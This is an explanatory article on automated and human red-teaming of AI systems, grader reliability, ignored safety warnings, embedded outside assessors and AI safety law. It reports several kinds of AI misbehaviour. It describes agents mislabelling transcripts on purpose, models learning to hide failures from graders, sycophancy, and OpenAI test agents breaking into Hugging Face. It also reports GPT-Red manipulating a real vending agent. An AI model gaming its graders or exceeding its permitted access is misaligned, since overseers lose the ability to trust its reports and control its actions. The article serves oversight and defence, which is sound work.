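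OpenAI also tried GPT-Red outside the simulator, on an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got a new $100 item for the same amount, and cancelled another customer's order. Skills learned in simulation can therefore carry over to a real system, though one test isn't enough to tell how often they do. In a separate test with ten tasks, GPT-Red got sensitive data out of a coding agent in more tasks than GPT-5.5 did when simply prompted to attack, which is some evidence that GPT-Red's special training helped.

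### Blind spots that tester and target share

A company that builds both the tester and the target may well give them the same weaknesses. Suppose the email assistant forwards a supplier a manager's calendar that includes an appointment at a cancer clinic. If the assistant did not treat the calendar as private, a grader based on the same model may not either, in which case the company would record a pass. Anthropic's two shop agents ran on one model and both responded favorably to the illegal onion contract, which shows how easily a tester and its target could share a weakness.

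Using another developer's model as the auditor or grader may not be a sufficient remedy, because models from different developers can share weaknesses. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more worrying behaviour, especially when users asked for help with misuse. Every model from either company except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

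A test with planted flaws can reveal some of these gaps. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* describes a red-teaming agent that found seven of the ten quirks researchers had planted. With only ten quirks, its true detection rate could be between about 35% and 93%. It had trouble with subtle quirks such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research. Missing these is more worrying than the 30% miss rate suggests, because people are also likely to overlook them. Newer agents are probably better at this, but a company has to repeat the test with its current agents to find out.

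### When the grader makes mistakes

Even a grader that is right about 99% of the time can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an overnight run produces 10,000 transcripts, of which ten contain a real failure. The grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless transcripts (9,990) | About 100 | About 9,890 |

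The grader flags about 109 transcripts, but only nine are real failures. If the company counted every flag as a failure, it would report a failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem. If the real false-alarm rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the grader would flag about 99 transcripts, and a company that subtracted 100 false alarms would estimate a negative number of failures. When failures are this rare, a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate makes the estimate useless, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts.

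Reading 109 transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours, so each night of testing creates more than a day's work for two people. If staff have time for only 20, chosen at random, they can expect to see one or two of the nine real failures. A second grader can reduce the number they need to read. If it keeps 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms, about 18 transcripts remain, eight of them real failures. It will probably do worse, because it is likely to misjudge the same transcripts as the first grader.

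None of this finds the failure that the grader missed. It is in one transcript among nearly 9,900, and a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including it. Staff should still read some unflagged transcripts, because over many nights this can reveal a kind of failure that the grader regularly misses.

The same grader also becomes less useful as the system gets safer. About 91% of its flags would be correct if 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts contained real failures, but only about 8% are correct once repairs have reduced that number to ten. Automated testing was meant to avoid inattention, but reviewers who dismiss eleven false alarms for every real failure are likely to start dismissing real failures too.

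A grader might also give wrong grades on purpose. In simulations that Anthropic describes as early warning signs, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A company can check for this by slipping in transcripts whose correct grades it knows, which will also catch ordinary mistakes.

### Training against the tester

Developers want to use the results of automated tests to train the next model. OpenAI has added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of every release since GPT-5.3, and this seems to have worked. Help Net Security reports that on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI measured no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

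How safe GPT-5.6 looks depends greatly on the attacks. It failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but The Decoder reports a failure rate of about 3.8% against stronger ones. When OpenAI tried some of the strongest attacks GPT-Red had found, fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% against GPT-5. These figures are encouraging signs of progress, but the 0.05% comes from the attacker the model trained against, so it is the weakest guide to what a new attacker could do.

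Training a model against a grader creates a similar problem, because the grader becomes a much worse test of that model. Suppose a model fails in 1% of sessions, and the grader can detect only half of these failures. Developers train the model until the detectable failures become ten times rarer, but the others stay as common as before. The measured failure rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, while the true rate falls only from 1% to 0.55%. The same grader now catches about 9% of failures instead of 50%.

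The model may also learn to fail in ways the grader can't detect, for example by leaving an awkward step out of its report. The true failure rate might then hardly drop. A company can guard against this by keeping one grader and one set of attacks out of training, and by having people grade a fresh sample of transcripts each month. If the human grades stop improving while the automatic ones keep getting better, the developers are probably training the model to satisfy the grader.

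### Dividing the work

A reasonable division gives models the repetitive work and gives people the decisions about what matters:

| Work | Who should lead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding variations on a known attack | Models | OpenAI gives GPT-Red attacks that people invented and has it look for variations |
| Testing after every change | Models | Speed and cost, though no study has measured the benefit |
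| Attacks using conversation or images | People, for now | GPT-Red is weaker at both |
| Choosing which harms to look for | People | Microsoft's experience, not an experiment |
| Judging difficult or specialised results | Human experts | OpenAI's warning that better models require more knowledgeable judges |

Kumari reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and that Google DeepMind uses automated assessments alongside specialist human red teams. This shows that the companies don't yet trust automation alone, but it is weak evidence for any particular split between automated and human testing. MIT Technology Review reports that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told the magazine that it would be very useful to know where human testing is most needed.

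A company can start to answer that for its own systems by giving its automated tester and a small human team the same version of a system every few months and comparing the flaws they find. If the people keep finding problems with permissions that the tool misses, they should focus on permissions, and the tool's developers know what to improve. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the tool, because the new version may find flaws that only people found before, or miss flaws that the old version caught.

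## Independence, follow-up and outside assessors

A red team with fresh ideas, alert testers and an up-to-date copy of the system can still achieve little, because other people usually decide what it may test, how long it has and whether anyone fixes what it finds.

If a team finds 80% of a system's flaws and developers properly repair 40% of those, the round removes 32% of the flaws. A team that finds only 50% removes more, 45%, if developers properly repair 90% of what it reports. A company may therefore gain more from acting on reports than from hiring better testers. Ignoring reports probably also discourages testers from searching hard in later rounds.

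### How a company weakens its own red team

The Defense Science Board's 2003 report lists several ways red teams fail. A team may not take its assignment seriously, or it may lose its independence as the bureaucracy around it absorbs it. It may work so far from decision-makers, or have so little contact with the team it is testing, that everyone treats it as a critic on the sidelines. It may also leak its findings and lose its leaders' trust. The board wanted red teams to have a senior leader's protection and to be independent but accountable.

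In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) found similar problems in generative AI testing. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, two in pilot interviews and 15 in the formal study. Of those 15, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

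Red teaming often started late. Eleven interviewees said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. By then a serious finding can delay the launch, which makes the person who reports it unpopular. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team found a basic flaw in a weather-forecasting system that the defenders had no way to repair. The team's leaders were furious and ordered it to stop the attacks.

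Companies also narrowed the scope of testing. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot use them. A team that tests this way can finish the list without noticing that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in polite language. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender. Ren and colleagues call this practice of settling for the minimum "organizational mediocracy".

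Some red teams were too junior to resist such pressure. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. It is hard for an intern who needs a reference to tell a senior engineer that his design is unsafe. Most companies also gave no formal psychological support to testers who had to view disturbing material. Some men who were uncomfortable reviewing pornographic output left or moved to other work, and managers increasingly gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

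One researcher said testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, which makes them less creative. This seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' finding that attackers do better when they know the defence, but both can be true if technical details help testers while the developers' opinions about where to look narrow the search. A company can give its red team the code and documents without letting the developers choose the targets.

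The interviews show that these pressures exist but not how common they are, because all the participants worked in China and the researchers found some of them through other participants. Nobody measured how many flaws the pressures caused testers to miss.

### Two ignored warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that they worried the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a New York Times article republished by DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

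They spoke anonymously, but the Times saw messages supporting their account. Nobody can know whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. But monitoring was a relevant concern, because Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the incident exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of internal tests.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all reports of security problems seriously, had internal channels for them, and had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said the company had slowed some development while it strengthened security in research and testing. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses.

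Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, is one of those independent researchers, and he remembers a slower response. He said his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme and reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. But if a report gets attention only when its author knows the right people, a stranger or a new employee will have trouble getting anything fixed.

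The two employees' warning was a finding, even though it didn't come from an attack. If OpenAI had recorded it with an owner and a deadline, an executive who wanted to continue the tests would have had to accept the risk under their own name.

### Remedies inside the company

No published study has compared AI companies that use the following remedies with companies that don't. The argument for them is based on the failures described above and on practice in other fields.

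A red team should report to someone whose goals don't depend on the launch date. This matters most for pay and promotion, because a tester whose manager runs the product can't safely ignore a hint to let the defenders win. The team should also choose some of its own targets, and its report should list anything the product team asked it to leave out. It still needs direct contact with whoever makes the deployment decision, or it will be sidelined, as the Defense Science Board warned.

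Someone independent of the product team also needs the authority to delay deployment. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. This is encouraging, but it is hard to judge what the delays achieved without knowing when and why the committee acted.

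Those delays applied to releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a power that applies only at release would have come too late. During a long internal deployment, the head of the red team could be allowed to pause a system for three days, after which a senior executive would have to decide in writing whether to resume. If a pause costs $1 million and an incident costs $20 million, pauses are worthwhile as long as more than one in 20 prevents an incident.

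Each finding needs an owner and a deadline, but the deadline matters only if missing it has consequences. For example, if an agent can leak files through a certain tool, its permission to use that tool could expire automatically at the deadline unless someone has verified the fix. A senior manager could extend the deadline but would have to give the red team a reason.

The person who made a repair shouldn't be the only one to retest it, because they are likely to test the case they had in mind when they made it. Suppose a red team reports 40 flaws and developers mark 36 as repaired. Someone else retests those 36 and finds that nine of the repairs don't work. The company has recorded 90% of the flaws as repaired, but the true figure is 27 of 40, or about two-thirds.

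Outside reviews can have the same gap. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in July and August 2026. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Staff also need a safe way to disagree with a manager's decision. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other staff from telling outsiders about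 problems. A company could let any employee attach a written objection to a deployment decision, and send the decision and the objection to the board's safety committee. If thousands of staff file no objections in a year, the committee should ask whether staff trust the process.

### What outside assessors add

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has nearly the same access as an employee and usually works in the company's offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, want AI companies to start using embedded assessors now, first to examine how the companies monitor and limit their internal agents and whether their models are aligned.

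Staff usually know the system better than outside assessors do. They remember why somebody added an odd exception two years ago, while an assessor first has to discover it. In the first investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the outside researchers had two days on site, later extended to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had too much material to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. However, assessors who have worked at several companies know what normal practice is elsewhere, which staff may not.

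Outside assessors also start without the staff's habits, and in short exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI they found weaknesses that insiders had missed. That advantage probably fades. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because internal systems change so quickly, but after a year an assessor may be as used to the company's oddities as its staff are. The researchers suggest rotating assessors, or having colleagues who aren't embedded in the company review the findings. Rotation loses knowledge of the system, so replacing only part of the team at a time seems sensible.

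Under the proposal, assessors get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, plus anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. This includes access to systems, documents and people, so that assessors can check each against the others. For instance, a policy may require someone to review every alert within a day, while the logs show that reviews take a week and the engineer on duty explains that half the alerts go to an inbox nobody reads.

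Independence is the main reason to bring in outsiders, but hiring them doesn't guarantee it. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to control what they publish, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and payment that depends on the result. They also suggest a waiting period before assessors can join a company they assessed or its competitors. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

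The timing of an assessment also affects its independence. A company that chooses when to invite assessors may wait until it expects good results, while a company on a fixed schedule has time to tidy up before each visit. Nuclear and food inspectors therefore sometimes arrive unannounced. Unannounced visits would be harder for an AI company to accommodate, because it has to vet visitors and prepare secure devices for them, but assessors permanently based at the company could inspect without notice.

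Under the proposal, assessors would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. The company would also say publicly which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress.

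Companies worry that assessors could take secrets to a rival, and supporting assessors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these drawbacks. Their judgement is plausible, but it is based on other industries and a few short pilots, and no AI company has yet tried the full arrangement.

Outside assessors could also help a company measure whether its internal red team is becoming less effective. If they test a system without seeing the internal team's findings, the company can use capture-recapture to compare the two sets of findings and estimate the internal team's detection rate. Repeating this over time could show whether that rate is falling.

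### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would begin the work. Their tasks are fairly narrow:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's involvement to talk properly with staff it hasn't approved |
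| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, with a broader review of monitoring still to be agreed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

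Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides plan a broader one of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

This is useful work. Transluce, for example, can judge whether OpenAI's tests would catch the problems they are meant to. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor with a narrow task might never hear a complaint like the one the two employees made before the Hugging Face attack.

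The rules on talking to staff make this more likely. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story from NPR, reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

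Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects the company from rumours, but an employee's account may stay private if no document supports it. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. It can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring. CNA reports that METR and Redwood published only a broad summary of a 61-page report from that review and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

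OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon.

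Some of the critics have reasons to be hostile to OpenAI. Korbak had just lost his job there, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing the company. But Apollo's published terms alone show that its team has less access than an employee, who can talk to any colleague without asking first.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and speak with staff. As described, this access is broader than what OpenAI has offered.

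The objection is that Accenture has financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

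The business that Accenture runs with Anthropic is a bigger problem for its independence as an assessor than the fee. A damaging report on Anthropic could hurt that business, which might be worth much more than the fee. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and a fee agreed in advance needn't depend on the findings. US securities rules define which business relationships compromise a financial auditor's independence, but there are no equivalent rules for AI assessors yet.

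Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A company can still have some influence over assessors it doesn't pay. METR received no payment for a recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's assessors may also have competing interests. For example, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

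Until somebody sets common rules, Anthropic could have a nonprofit with no commercial ties recheck a random sample of Accenture's conclusions, including some favourable ones, since any softening would appear there.

### What the law requires

Duties to test, to disclose and to undergo an audit are easy to confuse. A law can make a company publish its safety plan without making it attack its own systems, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed a weak plan. Four laws matter most for internal use:

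| Law | In force | Testing | Disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The company follows its own published plan, which must cover internal use | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments and reports of critical incidents | Not required |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models | Documentation and reports of serious incidents | Not in the act, but its code of practice calls for outside evaluators |
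| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The company follows its own published plan | Incident reports within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, if the state's usual rule applies | The company writes its own plan | The company publishes the plan | Every year |

California's law comes closest to addressing internal deployment directly. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law limits "catastrophic" to risks such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most flaws a red team finds, such as an agent deleting a colleague's files, fall far below that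 threshold.

SB 53 also gives dissenting staff some legal protection. A company may not retaliate against staff who manage these risks for reporting, with reasonable cause, a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules make it harder for a company to ignore a serious warning, but they don't require it to agree.

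In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove these allegations.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that explicitly requires adversarial testing. But its duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and its recitals suggest an exception for some purely internal uses, so it is debatable whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The case is clearer for a model that staff use for months before release, because the company will eventually have to show that it assessed the risks.

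Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Such testing differs from an audit of whether the company keeps its promises.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Illinois laws passed by the end of May normally take effect the following January unless they set another date.

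An annual audit could catch a company that skips the rounds it promised. None of OpenAI's four assessors has that task. But the audit's value depends on how specific the company's plan is. If the plan promises only to "test models before internal use", one afternoon of red teaming might satisfy the auditor. A plan that names the systems, the hours, the owner of each finding and the deadline for repairs gives the auditor specific commitments to check. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September also promises outside auditors, but it is voluntary.
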